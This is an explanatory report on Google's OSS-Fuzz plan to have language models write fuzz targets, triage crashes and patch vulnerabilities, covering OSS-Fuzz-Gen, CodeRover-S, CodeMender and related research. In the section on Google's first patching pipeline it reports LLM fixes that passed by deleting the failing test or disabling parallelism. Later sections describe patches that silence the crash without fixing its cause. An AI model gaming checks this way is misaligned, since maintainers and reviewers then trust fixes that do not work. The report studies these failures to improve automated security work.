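# Oliver Chang's roadmap for automated vulnerability finding, triage and patching with AI

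## The plan that Chang and colleagues published in 2023 and 2024

OSS-Fuzz is a free service that Google has run since 2016 to test open-source software for security bugs. Oliver Chang, a Google engineer, leads the service and has worked on it since its first months. In 2023 and 2024, Chang and other members of the OSS-Fuzz team set out a plan to hand the remaining manual work to large language models (LLMs), which would write the test code, sort the crashes, find their causes and repair the faulty code.

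### Fuzzing, fuzz targets and OSS-Fuzz

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to expose bugs by making it crash. UC Riverside's *Fuzzing*, a set of lecture slides, uses the example of a web server, which browsers normally ask for a page with a line such as "GET /index.html HTTP/1.1". A fuzzer sends the server many slightly broken versions of that line, such as one with a long run of the letter A in place of "GET" or one with a row of slashes where one belongs, and watches for errors. Some fuzzers build their inputs from a grammar of the format, while others damage valid samples, for instance by flipping single bits.

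A fuzzer produces raw bytes, but most functions in a software library take more structured input. A fuzz target is a short piece of code that shapes the fuzzer's bytes into arguments and passes them to the function under test (many papers call it a fuzz driver or a harness). The OSS-Fuzz team used the example of a function that decodes base64 text. It takes four arguments: an output buffer, the text, the length of the text and a choice of character set. A fuzz target for this function has to create the buffer, take a piece of text from the random bytes, pass its true length and pick a character set. If the target passes the wrong length, the function may well crash even though it contains no bug.

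A program that reads a few bytes past the end of a buffer often keeps running normally, so testers build a sanitizer into it, which stops the program when it misuses memory and reports the error and the function calls that led to it. Testers also measure line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing, because testing can't reveal a bug on a line that never runs.

OSS-Fuzz puts these parts together for projects that could not easily set them up alone. The maintainers (the people, often volunteers, responsible for a project) supply build instructions and fuzz targets. Google then builds the project with sanitizers, fuzzes it continuously on its own machines and reports what it finds. In *OSS-Fuzz*, published five months after launch, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) counted 47 projects and over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential security vulnerabilities. By May 2025,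 the service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs across 1,000 projects, according to its home page, Google's *OSS-Fuzz*.

### The August 2023 experiment

By 2023 fuzzers ran automatically, but people still had to write the fuzz targets. Google reported in *AI-Powered Fuzzing*, an August 2023 post, that the service covered only about 30% of a project's code on average. Recent research suggested that adding more fuzz targets to each project would raise that figure most. But writing a fuzz target, like writing a unit test, requires knowledge of the particular project, and the team thought a full set was a lot to ask of volunteers. The plan therefore started with automating the writing of fuzz targets.

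The team built a framework that connected OSS-Fuzz to an LLM and ran from start to finish without human help. Fuzz Introspector, an existing OSS-Fuzz tool, first identified a promising piece of code that fuzzing had barely reached. The framework built a prompt from that code and information about the project, and the LLM generated a fuzz target. If the target didn't compile, the framework sent the compiler errors back to the LLM for revision. Once a target ran, the framework measured whether line coverage had changed.

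None of the early targets compiled. After the team revised the prompts several times, projects gained between 1.5% and 31% in coverage. The best-documented case, and probably the top of that range, is tinyxml2, a small library for reading XML files, whose line coverage rose from 38% to 69% with no intervention by the team. The team estimated that achieving this manually would have taken at least a day, and that manually covering every OSS-Fuzz project would take several years.

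A range of gains leaves out the projects where nothing worked. *When Fuzzing Meets LLMs* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that the team tried 31 projects and that 14 got new targets that compiled and raised coverage.

One of the experiment's targets rediscovered CVE-2022-3602, a known vulnerability in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. (A CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.) The bug was in a part of OpenSSL that no earlier target had covered, and the team took this as a sign that wider coverage would turn up bugs that fuzzing was missing. The experiment found no new vulnerabilities. The result was reasonable evidence that the target could reach previously uncovered code, but finding a known bug is a much easier test than finding an unknown one.

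Google ended the post with three longer-term goals. The team wanted OSS-Fuzz to generate new fuzz targets continuously as a built-in feature, with "zero manual involvement". They also wanted to extend generation from C and C++ to other languages, such as Python and Java. Finally, they wanted to automate how projects join OSS-Fuzz, so that nobody would have to write even the first target.

### Five steps from an empty file to a fix

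In January 2024 Google open-sourced the framework, now known as OSS-Fuzz-Gen, and released early results on using LLMs to repair bugs. *How Effective Are They?* (2023), by outside researchers who examined the code, reported that the framework repaired build errors but ignored errors that a faulty target caused at run time. At that stage the framework stopped once a target compiled, and Google's team then checked by hand whether the target was any good.

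Chang, Dongge Liu and Jonathan Metzman published a fuller plan in Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* in November 2024. They divided a developer's work in fuzzing a project into five steps and proposed that an LLM take over all of them.

1. **Draft a fuzz target.** A developer would read the source code, the documentation, the unit tests and other code that uses the function. The prompt supplies the same material. The team had indexed projects across OSS-Fuzz to collect it automatically, because a model that lacks a detail tends to invent one.
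2. **Fix compilation errors.** The model receives the compiler's messages and corrects the target. In one published example the draft had used a data type that did not exist in the library.
3. **Run the target briefly and fix its obvious mistakes.** A target that crashes at once is probably faulty itself. One target for the database engine SQLite tried to open a piece of data in a table that nobody had created. The model worked out the cause and added a command to create the table first.
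4. **Run the target for longer and triage the crashes.** Triage means deciding whether a crash is a real bug, what caused it and whether it matters for security. The model sees the crash report, the fuzz target and the relevant project code, and has to blame either the target or the project. For a crash in the compression library snappy, it correctly blamed the target, which had freed a block of memory while snappy still needed it.
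5. **Fix the vulnerability.** The model suggests a patch.

Chang, Liu and Metzman wrote that their LLM could now carry out the first four steps. They had no results yet for the fifth, only collaborations with other researchers. Their list of next tasks shows that the fourth step was less finished than the first three.

That list, under the heading "Up next", had three items. The first was to make triage reliable enough that it needed no human review, so that OSS-Fuzz could report new vulnerabilities to maintainers automatically. People still had to review the crashes, and the team suspected that its results contained more vulnerabilities that it had not had time to report. Many crashes come from errors in the generated targets themselves. *FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which Chang co-authored, later addressed this problem.

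The second item was to move to agents, which plan their own steps and use tools to gather information and check their results. In the 2024 system, a fixed program determined what to ask the model and when. The team had already noticed that a model with access to a real debugger was more likely to reach the right answer. The third item was to build the research into OSS-Fuzz as a feature, so that finding and patching vulnerabilities would run as one automatic process. This extended the first of the 2023 goals to include patching.

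### What the generated targets found

The evidence for the first three steps consists of coverage gains and bugs found. In January 2024 Google reported tests on more than 300 C and C++ projects, with line coverage up by as much as 29% across 160 of them. OSS-Fuzz-Gen's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *oss-fuzz-gen*, describes one such run with over 1,300 test cases from 297 projects. It counts a target as valid if it adds any coverage at all. By that generous definition, the framework succeeded in a little over half of the projects. Chang, Liu and Metzman later described a "long tail" of projects for which the model had not produced any working targets.

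By November 2024 the number of projects with coverage gains had risen from 160 to 272, and the generated targets had reached more than 370,000 lines that no earlier target had run. The average was roughly 1,360 lines per project, but the gains were spread very unevenly. The team highlighted a project that went from 77 covered lines to 5,434, an increase of 7,000%. According to the documentation, this was onednn, where the old targets had compiled only 210 lines of the project. The new targets brought in thousands more, so the percentage mostly reflects how little the old targets had touched. A more informative example is mruby, an interpreter for the Ruby programming language, where generated targets covered 34,493 of roughly 71,000 lines and existing targets had covered none.

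The purpose of increasing coverage was to find bugs. The number of newly found vulnerabilities rose from two in January 2024, in cJSON and libplist, to 26 by November, all in projects that OSS-Fuzz had already fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours in total. The documentation later listed 30 bugs, 19 of them out-of-bounds reads, in which a program reads memory outside the intended buffer. Such reads can leak data or crash a program, but they are usually less useful to an attacker than out-of-bounds writes. Only one of the 30 bugs is credited to an agent, and the rest came from the older, fixed sequence of prompts.

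The most prominent of the 26 was CVE-2024-9143, in OpenSSL. Chang, Liu and Metzman presented it as one of the first vulnerabilities LLMs had discovered in critical software, along with a bug in SQLite that another Google system had found shortly before.

The bug concerns elliptic-curve cryptography, which does its arithmetic in a finite number system. In the kind written GF(2^m), every element is a polynomial whose coefficients are 0 or 1. After each multiplication, the software divides the result by a fixed "field polynomial" and keeps the remainder. This works only if the field polynomial can't be factored, so its constant term has to be 1, because a polynomial with a constant term of 0 is divisible by x. Some of OpenSSL's low-level functions let the calling program supply the field polynomial. If the program took one from an untrusted source and its constant term was 0, those functions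 could read or write memory outside the bounds of an array.

OpenSSL (2024) warned in its security advisory that the error could crash an application and might conceivably let an attacker run code remotely. It rated the severity low because, as far as its developers knew, every protocol that uses elliptic curves either restricts itself to a list of named curves or encodes the parameters in a format that cannot express the bad value. Website certificates use such a format. To be vulnerable, an application would have to accept curves in some "exotic" encoding, and OpenSSL thought few if any did. It left the fix for the next regular release instead of issuing a special one.

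Press accounts blurred this distinction. The security company ReversingLabs called the vulnerability critical in an article that credits the post to Chang, Liu and Metzman, but they had used that word to describe the library.

The find is impressive because the bug had long gone unnoticed in one of the most heavily tested open-source libraries. Chang, Liu and Metzman estimated that it had probably been there for two decades and that no existing human-written fuzz target could have reached it. OSS-Fuzz-Gen played no part after the discovery. Google reported the bug on 16 September 2024, and Viktor Dukhovni wrote the fix, which OpenSSL published on 16 October.

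The bug in cJSON, a library that reads the JSON data format, was a lesser find, but the team learned more about its own method from it. A person had already written a fuzz target for the function that contained the bug. The generated target called the same function and found the vulnerability that the older one had missed. Line coverage records whether a line ran, but not the values it ran with. For example, if a line copies *n* bytes into a 100-byte buffer, a test with *n* = 10 marks the line as covered but doesn't reveal the overflow at *n* = 101. Line coverage also doesn't record flags and configuration settings, which can make the program run the same lines in a different state.

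This is a reason to keep generating varied targets for code that already counts as covered. It also makes the 370,000 newly covered lines a poor guide to how many bugs remain in them. The three posts contain no comparison with targets from other automatic tools, or with what an expert would have written in the same time, so the 26 vulnerabilities are the firmer evidence.

### The 2023 goals in 2026

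Of the three goals from August 2023, the one about languages has advanced the most. OSS-Fuzz-Gen can write targets for Java and Python as well as C and C++. (OSS-Fuzz itself also fuzzes Rust, Go and JavaScript, for which people supply the targets.) Java was harder than C because the model has to construct objects properly, close the resources it opens and distinguish an exception that the library throws on purpose from a real failure. AppSec Adventures' *Enhancing Java Fuzzing with LLMs* (2024), a summary of the team's Java work, reports that 280 of 592 candidate targets compiled and 102 of those explored any code, about one in six of all the candidates. The newest models that OSS-Fuzz-Gen's documentation names are GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, both from 2024, so these rates may not be a good guide to what current models could do.

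OSS-Fuzz does not yet offer continuous generation of fuzz targets without manual work. Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced automated patches for the service in July 2026, in *From Finding to Fixing*. They mentioned model-written targets as something Google had shown in 2023, and still listed maintaining fuzz targets as a burden on maintainers. They pointed new projects to the "standard onboarding workflow". According to *Intro to OSS-Fuzz-Gen*, a student talk, this workflow requires a developer to write the first fuzz targets and three configuration files, which describe the project, set up the build environment and build the targets. The talk says OSS-Fuzz-Gen is meant to produce all of this from just the address of a code repository. That would meet the third goal, but Kilian and Ingram did not offer new projects this option.

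The research code has stayed in use. By about August 2025, 27 contributors had made 742 commits to it, more than half of them in the preceding year. Chang also co-authored a 2026 conference paper on the false positives the code produces.

Work on the code has also exposed an obstacle that the 2023 goals did not mention. A fuzz target is useful only while its project still builds, and Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Keeping Fuzzers on Duty* that about 20% of the projects in OSS-Fuzz are stuck in build failure. These projects stay broken partly because repairs often require both Google's staff, who know the fuzzing infrastructure, and the maintainers, who know the project.

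Zhao and colleagues, among them Dongge Liu of the OSS-Fuzz team, built an LLM agent called FuzzMedic for these repairs. It traces the error message back to the change that probably caused it, looks up rules drawn from past repairs, applies a patch and rebuilds the project. It records which of six stages the build reached. If a patch gets the build to a later stage, FuzzMedic continues from there, and if the build falls back to an earlier stage, it restores an earlier version of the files. FuzzMedic repaired 62 of 128 past failures, while the best competing system repaired 27. Without the ability to restore earlier files, FuzzMedic repaired 42. The comparison somewhat favors FuzzMedic because the researchers chose its time limits on the same 128 cases and the competing systems ran on different budgets. When each case was capped at 15 minutes, the competitor did better.

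A person checked each of FuzzMedic's patches before it went to the maintainers, who have merged 29 of them, including repairs for three projects that had been broken for more than a year. Zhao and colleagues also ran FuzzMedic through a proposed change to the OSS-Fuzz-Gen code, which they describe as an experiment and not as adoption by Google.

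## Sorting real bugs from false crashes without human review

False positive crashes are the main obstacle to the 2024 goal of triage without human review. They come from faulty fuzz targets or from inputs that the tested function could never receive in real use.

### Why generated targets crash falsely

When a fuzzer feeds a program files or command-line arguments, the inputs go through the same checks as real data, so a crash usually means a real bug. OSS-Fuzz-Gen instead calls inner functions directly, because many OSS-Fuzz projects already have targets for their public functions but still have low coverage deeper in the code. This reaches rarely tested code quickly, but it skips the checks and preparation that the functions' real callers would do.

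Amusuo and colleagues illustrate the problem with crxDecodePlane, an internal function of the image library libraw. The function assumes that the pointer it receives leads to a complete image object, and reads the object's fields without checking. A generated target passed it a buffer of up to 2,048 random bytes, so the function crashes whenever the buffer is too small. If every real caller passes a proper image, the crash is not a bug in libraw.

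Some false crashes are easier to recognize, such as the snappy crash in Google's November 2024 post, where the whole mistake is visible in the target's own code. According to the model's explanation, the target gave snappy a list of pointers to chunks of data but kept the data itself in a temporary variable. When that variable went out of scope, the program freed the data, and snappy then tried to read it. The crash looks like a bug in snappy because the sanitizer reported that snappy's compression code had read freed memory.

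To judge one crash in flexbuffers, a library for a compact data format, a model has to read more than the target's code. The library's function GetRoot reads the last two bytes of a buffer to find how the data is stored, without checking that the buffer has two bytes. A generated target passed a single byte, and GetRoot read outside the buffer. The project's code lacks the check, so a model that has to blame either the target or the project, as in 2024, could reasonably choose the project. But when the project's command-line tool, flatc, processes a file, it first calls VerifyBuffer, which checks that the buffer is at least three bytes long. No file given to flatc can cause this crash, and a model can only find that out by reading the code that calls GetRoot.

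### OSS-Fuzz-Gen's agents

By 2025 OSS-Fuzz-Gen divided the work among four agents. The Prototyper writes the first version of a fuzz target, using a compiler and a tool for searching the project's code. After the target runs, the Coverage Analyzer suggests ways to reach more code, and the Crash Analyzer examines any crash with a debugger and attributes it to either the target or the project. The Enhancer then revises the target, and the cycle repeats until the system classifies a crash as a real bug, coverage stops rising, or it reaches a fixed number of rounds.

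Amusuo and colleagues, including Chang, added two agents. Before any target exists, the Function Analyzer reads the function and its callers and writes rules for calling the function. These rules cover how to construct the inputs, which values they may take, how they relate to each other (a pointer and its length, for example) and what setup and cleanup the function needs. For crxDecodePlane, the rules required a valid image object, a prior call to a setup function and a plane number below the number of planes in the image.

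The Crash Validation agent examines crashes that the Crash Analyzer has attributed to the project. It uses the crash report and the Crash Analyzer's explanation, and reads the calling code to see whether the program could produce the input that caused the crash from one of its entry points. If it decides not, it marks the crash as false and recommends changes to the Enhancer. The team wanted both agents because rules strict enough to prevent every false crash would also hide real bugs.

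### The test on 1,555 functions

The team tested the agents between July and September 2025 on 1,555 functions from 336 OSS-Fuzz projects, using Gemini 2.5 Pro. OSS-Fuzz-Gen made ten attempts at each function, with up to five rounds of revision per attempt, and ran each target for five minutes.

The rules reduced crashes by 4.8%, from 5,080 to 4,835. The paper's table gives a total reduction of 15%, but it adds the percentages for three subsets of the functions. Coverage hardly changed, so the drop wasn't due to the targets testing less. About 70% of the remaining crashes were still labeled false positives.

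The share of targets that followed every rule, as judged by Gemini, rose from 39% to 63%, a larger improvement than in the crash count. The team examined 20 of the remaining crashes to see why the rules had not prevented them. Twelve occurred in other functions that the target called, for which the agent had written no rules, and four occurred deeper in the chain of calls. Three resulted from incomplete rules, and one from a rule-breaking change that the Coverage Analyzer had suggested.

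The Crash Validation agent made a much larger difference, rejecting 1,696 of the 2,785 crashes that the Crash Analyzer had attributed to the project. The rejection rate was between 57% and 65% in each subset. That still left 1,089 crashes, probably with many duplicates, that a fully automatic system would have passed on to maintainers.

All six agents together cost $0.94 per target in model fees, including $0.08 for the two new ones. With ten attempts per function and several functions per project, the average was about $43.50 per project, not counting cloud computing. The team estimated a junior Google engineer's pay at about $70 an hour, so people remain in the process for reasons other than cost.

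### How reliable the verdicts were

The high rejection rate shows that the Crash Validation agent often disagreed with the Crash Analyzer, but not that the validation agent was right, so Amusuo and colleagues read 20 of its analyses. They judged ten reliable, meaning that the agent had followed the prescribed steps and supported every claim with source code. Four of those ten concerned real bugs.

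In six of the other ten, the agent misidentified where the crash happened or what caused it. Most of these errors began with the Crash Analyzer, whose explanation was wrong or incomplete, and the second agent filled the gaps with assumptions. In the remaining four, the agent overlooked callers or misjudged the conditions for the crash. This result is far from the reliability needed to stop human review, though it does not amount to an error rate of 50%, because an unreliable analysis can still reach the right verdict and 20 cases are few.

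The team also ran the agent three times on each of 200 crashes, and the verdict stayed the same for 68% of them. They treated this as a sign of accuracy because earlier research had found that consistent answers from language models are more often correct. But all three runs called the crash false in 130 cases and real in only six. This implies that at least one run called the crash real in roughly 70 cases, and that the runs agreed on fewer than a tenth of those. An automatic reporting system would depend on these verdicts that a crash is real. When the team removed the step-by-step instructions from the prompt, the results differed in 60% of cases.

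Of the ten inconsistent verdicts examined, five came from different assumptions about how people use the software, four from different views on whether real input could reach the function, and one from a disagreement about the root cause. In one case, the runs differed on whether a user might set a certain value to zero. In another, one run's reasoning was that three public functions could trigger the crash, while a second run's was, in effect, that the project always called those functions correctly.

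Better code reading alone would not resolve that last disagreement, because it depends on which callers count. The team defined entry points as functions that nothing else in the project calls, not counting tests. This works for a program like flatc, but other people's programs call a library's functions directly. A program that called GetRoot on a one-byte buffer without first calling VerifyBuffer would still crash, and whether that is a bug in flexbuffers depends on what its developers promise users.

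The team proposed building the complete program and generating an input that triggers the crash through a real entry point. For flexbuffers, this would mean a file that crashes flatc. Such a file would prove the bug without anyone having to trust a model's reasoning. But failing to find one would not show that none exists, so a system that reported only reproduced crashes would miss some real bugs. The team also considered fuzzing from public entry points from the start and steering the fuzzer towards deep functions. They expected this to be slow for functions far from the entry point, since every run has to execute all the code in between, and they called for measurements of the trade-off.

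*Orion* (Bazalii and Fleischer, 2025) describes an NVIDIA system that partly automates this sorting. Its triage agent filters out crashes caused by the fuzz target, groups those with the same cause, then writes a minimal program to reproduce each remaining crash and runs it against the function under test. This confirms that the crash is repeatable, but if the function is an inner one, it does not show that real input can reach the crash. A one-byte call to GetRoot, for example, would pass this check. Bazalii and Fleischer measured the quality of Orion's fuzz targets and the time it saved, but not the accuracy of its triage.

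### FuzzAgent and other newer systems

The best results on triage so far come from systems that mostly call public functions. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested one such system on 20 C and C++ libraries. The system analyzes crashes using the values in memory when the program crashed. A false crash in the video library libaom shows why those values matter. A generated target used one random byte to choose between two image formats but always allocated memory for the smaller one. When the byte selected the larger format, the encoder read past the end of the buffer. The crash report gave a location deep in libaom but did not include the format.

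PromeFuzz, an earlier system that classifies crashes using the crash report and summaries of the functions involved, classified this crash as a bug in libaom. FuzzAgent reproduces a crash in a debugger, reads the relevant values (here the format and the buffer positions) and looks for the rules that apply to them. It marks each rule as satisfied, violated or unresolved, and gathers more evidence until the unresolved rules no longer prevent a verdict.

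FuzzAgent recorded 1,098 crashes and reduced them to 128 candidate bugs. People then checked the candidates from FuzzAgent and three other systems:

| System | Crashes it called real bugs | Real | False | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzAgent | 128 | 102 | 26 | 20.31% |
| PromptFuzz | 89 | 5 | 84 | 94.38% |
| ProteusFuzz | 439 | 4 | 435 | 99.09% |
| PromeFuzz | 316 | 1 | 315 | 99.68% |

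Lyu and colleagues ran the rival systems themselves, all on the same model, DeepSeek V3.2. Differences in setup can't easily explain a gap this wide. But the rates cover only crashes that a system classified as real, so they don't measure how many real bugs each system discarded.

The researchers found the 26 false positives in two stages. They first reproduced and checked the crashes themselves, which removed 20 and left 108. Maintainers have acknowledged or fixed 90 of these, and 12 more await a verdict. The researchers withdrew the other six after hearing from maintainers. Three of the six were expected behavior under unwritten rules. For example, the video library libvpx ran out of memory on a huge image, but its format allows images of 65,536 by 65,536 pixels. Maintainers deferred two others as outside the scope of the current release, and only one was a plain error in the fuzz target.

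A better model would probably catch many of the first 20. When the researchers replayed them with the newer GLM-5.2, it correctly attributed 14 to the target. The replay included no real bugs, so a model that was just more likely to attribute any crash to the target would also have scored well.

These results don't transfer directly to OSS-Fuzz-Gen. FuzzAgent builds sequences of calls to public functions, whose rules are often documented, while OSS-Fuzz-Gen targets poorly covered inner functions across hundreds of projects. The percentages also aren't comparable, because FuzzAgent's 20% is the share of distinct candidates that people rejected, while OSS-Fuzz-Gen's 70% is the share of all crashes that its own agents labeled false. Lyu and colleagues found that FuzzAgent did far better than OSS-Fuzz-Gen on coverage and bugs found, but they left OSS-Fuzz-Gen out of the false-positive comparison.

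A closer match is HarnessAgent, presented in *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It writes fuzz targets for arbitrary functions, including internal ones. On 11 libraries it found 15 real bugs and 43 false ones, a false-positive rate of 74%. Yang and colleagues identify two problems that still prevent full automation, which are cost and the difficulty of separating real bugs from false positives.

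QuartetFuzz, the system described in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), applies something close to the remedy that Chang and colleagues proposed. A crash counts as valid only if a fuzz target could reproduce it using public functions alone. The system approximates this rule by choosing public functions that reach the code under test, or an inner function if there are none. Before any long fuzzing run, it also tests its own targets with inputs designed to expose their mistakes. Of 42 bug reports, maintainers confirmed or fixed 29 and rejected two. The published false-positive rate of 4.8% includes the 11 reports still awaiting an answer in the total, and the rate is 6.5% among the 31 with a verdict.

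The programming language may matter as well. *Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 crashes in Java libraries, and manual inspection found all of them genuine. They came from only three distinct bugs, too few to establish a false-crash rate.

### The case for and against removing human review

The strongest reason to remove people from triage is that OSS-Fuzz-Gen can produce crashes faster than anyone can read them. Fuzz targets written by people also cause false crashes. Sheng and colleagues audited 586 fuzz targets that OSS-Fuzz runs in production, most of them written by experienced developers, and found 53 faulty ones, 14 of which caused false crashes. Newer models have also surpassed those used in the tests of triage.

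A false report takes little effort to send but a lot of effort to check. When Sheng and colleagues approached 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about AI-generated targets, the maintainers who answered worried most about false reports. In FuzzAgent, human review lowered the proportion of false reports among those reaching maintainers from about one in five to one in eighteen, and Lyu and colleagues still treat it as part of their process. Better models should reduce the need for people to catch reasoning errors, but they have no access to rules that maintainers haven't written down. For those cases, Lyu and colleagues suggest recording each project's past decisions, such as the input sizes it accepts and the kinds of report it declines, and giving them to the agent that judges the crashes.

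## Generating fixes, from early experiments to patches in OSS-Fuzz

The last of the five steps in the 2024 plan was to fix the bug. Google had started testing automated fixes before it published the plan, but on its own code rather than OSS-Fuzz projects.

### Google's first pipeline

When Google released OSS-Fuzz-Gen in January 2024, it also announced that an LLM pipeline had fixed 15% of the bugs it was given. *AI-powered patching* (Nowakowski and Keller, 2024) describes the pipeline. The bugs came from unit tests that Google ran with sanitizers on its C/C++, Java and Go code.

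The pipeline reproduced each bug and chose a file to show the LLM, which could read only a limited amount of code. The file where a crash occurs is often not the one that needs changing. Asking the LLM to choose worked poorly, so the engineers trained a small separate model on thousands of past bugs to score the files. The LLM received the highest-scoring file in full and wrote a fix, which the pipeline turned into a code change and checked with tests and sanitizers. If a model failed after a few attempts, the pipeline tried another model.

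The first models fixed about 5% of the bugs. A version of Gemini that Google had trained on several thousand earlier fixes of the same kind fixed 15%. It did best on bugs where a program used a variable before giving it a value, which are fairly simple to fix.

Some of the fixes that passed the tests were bad. One removed the test that was failing. Another made parallel code run sequentially, with a comment saying the code could not run in parallel because of the bug. Google therefore had people review every fix twice. The first reviewers rejected 10–20%, and the engineers responsible for the code then accepted about 95% of the rest without discussion, a higher rate than for changes written by people. Nowakowski and Keller warned that the reviewers may have trusted the machine too much. By then, Google had added several hundred fixes to its code, each of which would have taken an engineer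 about two hours.

### CodeRover-S and the Kamailio bug

Chang and two Google colleagues, Dongge Liu and Abhishek Arya, then worked with researchers in Singapore on CodeRover-S, an agent for fixing bugs found by OSS-Fuzz. Zhang, Wang and colleagues reported the first results in a 2024 preprint, *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz*. The 2026 conference version, *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with Agentic AI in OSS-Fuzz*, has newer results and lists no Google authors.

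A bug in Kamailio, server software for internet telephony, shows why the agent needs more than a crash report. The sanitizer stopped Kamailio when q_memchr, a function that searches a block of memory, read a byte outside a buffer. The crash report listed the functions still running at that moment. The developers fixed the bug in skip_name, which had already finished and so was not listed.

The function skip_name is meant to move past the name at the start of a contact entry and shorten the recorded length of the remaining text to match. The faulty version moved the starting point first and then measured the distance from the new starting point, so it shortened the length by one however far it had moved. This left the recorded length too long, and a later function read past the end of the text. The developers swapped the two operations and made skip_name stop at semicolons.

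CodeRover-S runs the program on the crashing input, records every function that executes and adds the missing ones to the crash report. It also gives the LLM the names and types of the variables available at the faulty location, so that the LLM doesn't invent variables. It then runs the crashing input on each patched program. If no patch works, it starts again with a summary of what it has tried.

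Zhang and colleagues tested the agent on 588 past vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. They called a patch plausible if it compiled and the original input no longer triggered the bug. With OpenAI's o3-mini, CodeRover-S produced plausible patches for 61.1% of the vulnerabilities, up from 52.4% in the preprint, which used a set of the same size. On a random 30% of the set, the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.8%, compared with 61.6% for o3-mini. Without any of the researchers' additions for security bugs (the function records, type lists and summaries), Gemini still reached 66.7%. Changing the model therefore raised the rate about twice as much as those additions did.

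The researchers also tested the agent on 45 unfixed vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had made public in early 2025. It produced plausible patches for 33 of them (73.3%), but the researchers judged only 12 correct. Developers had already fixed three of those 12 bugs by then, so the researchers submitted the other nine patches. Maintainers merged five. For two others, someone else had fixed the bug first, and the last two went to inactive projects.

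### Plausible and correct patches

A correct patch removes the vulnerability for all inputs without changing the program's intended behavior. Zhang and colleagues inspected 88 plausible patches for the past vulnerabilities and found 40 of them correct. If those 88 are typical, the 71.8% success rate falls to about a third. Some of the wrong patches handled the crashing input but missed similar ones, such as text containing only spaces. Others changed unrelated parts of the program. Only 13 of the 40 correct patches did the same thing as the developers' official fix.

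Replaying one crash can't distinguish these cases, because it tests only one input. In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example from mruby, a Ruby interpreter that compiles a program into simpler instructions and then executes them. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into an array. In one case, the compiler used the wrong threshold and left 15 arguments unpacked. Because there were 15, the part of mruby that executes the instructions treated the first argument as the packed array and read memory out of bounds.

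The developers corrected the threshold in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check where the crash occurred, to confirm that the first argument was an array. This stopped the reported crash, but other routines that read arguments had no such check and could still crash. If the first argument was an ordinary array, the patched program also treated the array's contents as the full list of arguments and silently computed a wrong answer.

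### CodeMender

Google DeepMind's CodeMender, announced in October 2025, has more ways to look for the root cause, the programming error behind the crash. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) says the agent uses a debugger, a code browser, fuzzing and solvers that test whether a logical condition can be true. In one example, the crash report described a buffer overflow, but the actual error was in how the program tracked nested XML elements while reading a file.

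CodeMender also checks its patches by running tests and comparing the behavior of the old and new code, and a separate LLM reviews the differences for unintended changes. If a check fails, the agent revises the patch. It can also rewrite code that has no known bug. In the image library libwebp, it added annotations that make the compiler insert bounds checks. These checks would have stopped attackers from exploiting a 2023 vulnerability in the library that was used to attack iPhones.

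In its first six months, CodeMender produced 72 security fixes that open-source projects accepted, some in projects as large as 4.5 million lines. Human researchers reviewed every patch before submission. Popa and Flynn don't say how many patches the researchers or maintainers rejected, so readers can't calculate a success rate. They credit 13 people for the work, including Chang and Liu.

### Automated patches in OSS-Fuzz

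On 29 July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz. When OSS-Fuzz finds an eligible vulnerability, it sends the crash details and the relevant source code to CodeMender, which looks for the root cause and writes a patch. Kilian and Ingram say OSS-Fuzz tests each patch in an isolated environment to make sure it compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's functional tests. OSS-Fuzz then attaches the patch to the vulnerability report, and the maintainers decide whether to use it.

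The feature covers only memory-safety vulnerabilities, such as buffer overflows, in C and C++ projects, which is narrower than what CodeMender itself supports. Google had opened a preview of CodeMender to its cloud customers a week earlier, and Poireault (2026) reports in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* that it also covers Go, Java, Python, Ruby, Rust and JavaScript.

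C and C++ projects already in OSS-Fuzz receive patches without signing up, and can opt out by changing their configuration. Kilian and Ingram acknowledged that many maintainers are overwhelmed by AI-generated submissions that take more effort to review than they are worth. OSS-Fuzz therefore checks each project's contribution rules first and sends no patches if the project restricts AI-written code. During the beta, Google engineers also review the proposed patches, a step Kilian and Ingram call temporary.

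Google does not appear to have published figures on how many patches it has sent since the launch or how many of them maintainers have merged. Its later announcements concern the commercial side. For example, *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a November expansion of CodeMender for cloud customers, with new controls on AI agents. The best available evidence on this step therefore comes from tests of other agents.

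### Three independent tests in 2026

In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), members of Team Atlanta, which won DARPA's AIxCC contest for automated security systems, tested ten combinations of agent software and model on 63 crashes from the contest's final. Experts had planted the bugs in 24 C and Java projects, so the agents could not have memorized the fixes. Each agent had three attempts per crash and received the error messages from failed attempts. A patch had to compile, pass the project's tests and stop the crash. The team then manually reviewed the patches that passed.

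The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 bugs (71%), and the weakest about 36 (57%). An older version of Claude Code correctly fixed 33 in 2025. Depending on the combination, 20–40% of the patches that passed every automated check were wrong. The most common fault, found in 55 of 145 wrong patches, was a change to the program's normal behavior. For example, several agents added a needed check but made the function return early, which skipped the rest of its work. Another 38 patches treated the symptom without fixing the cause. Team Atlanta ran each combination only once, so small differences between combinations mean little.

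Shen and colleagues built PatchBench because an older test, SEC-bench, had become too easy to pass. On its 300 public vulnerabilities, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped 97.3% of the crashes. But about a quarter of the patches from the three agents they examined were nearly identical to the developers' own, which suggests that the models had seen those fixes in training.

PatchBench has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. The researchers chose only bugs that, like the one in Kamailio, need a fix in a function the crash report doesn't list. They moved each bug into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code so that a memorized patch would no longer fit. They then prepared a correct patch by hand for comparison.

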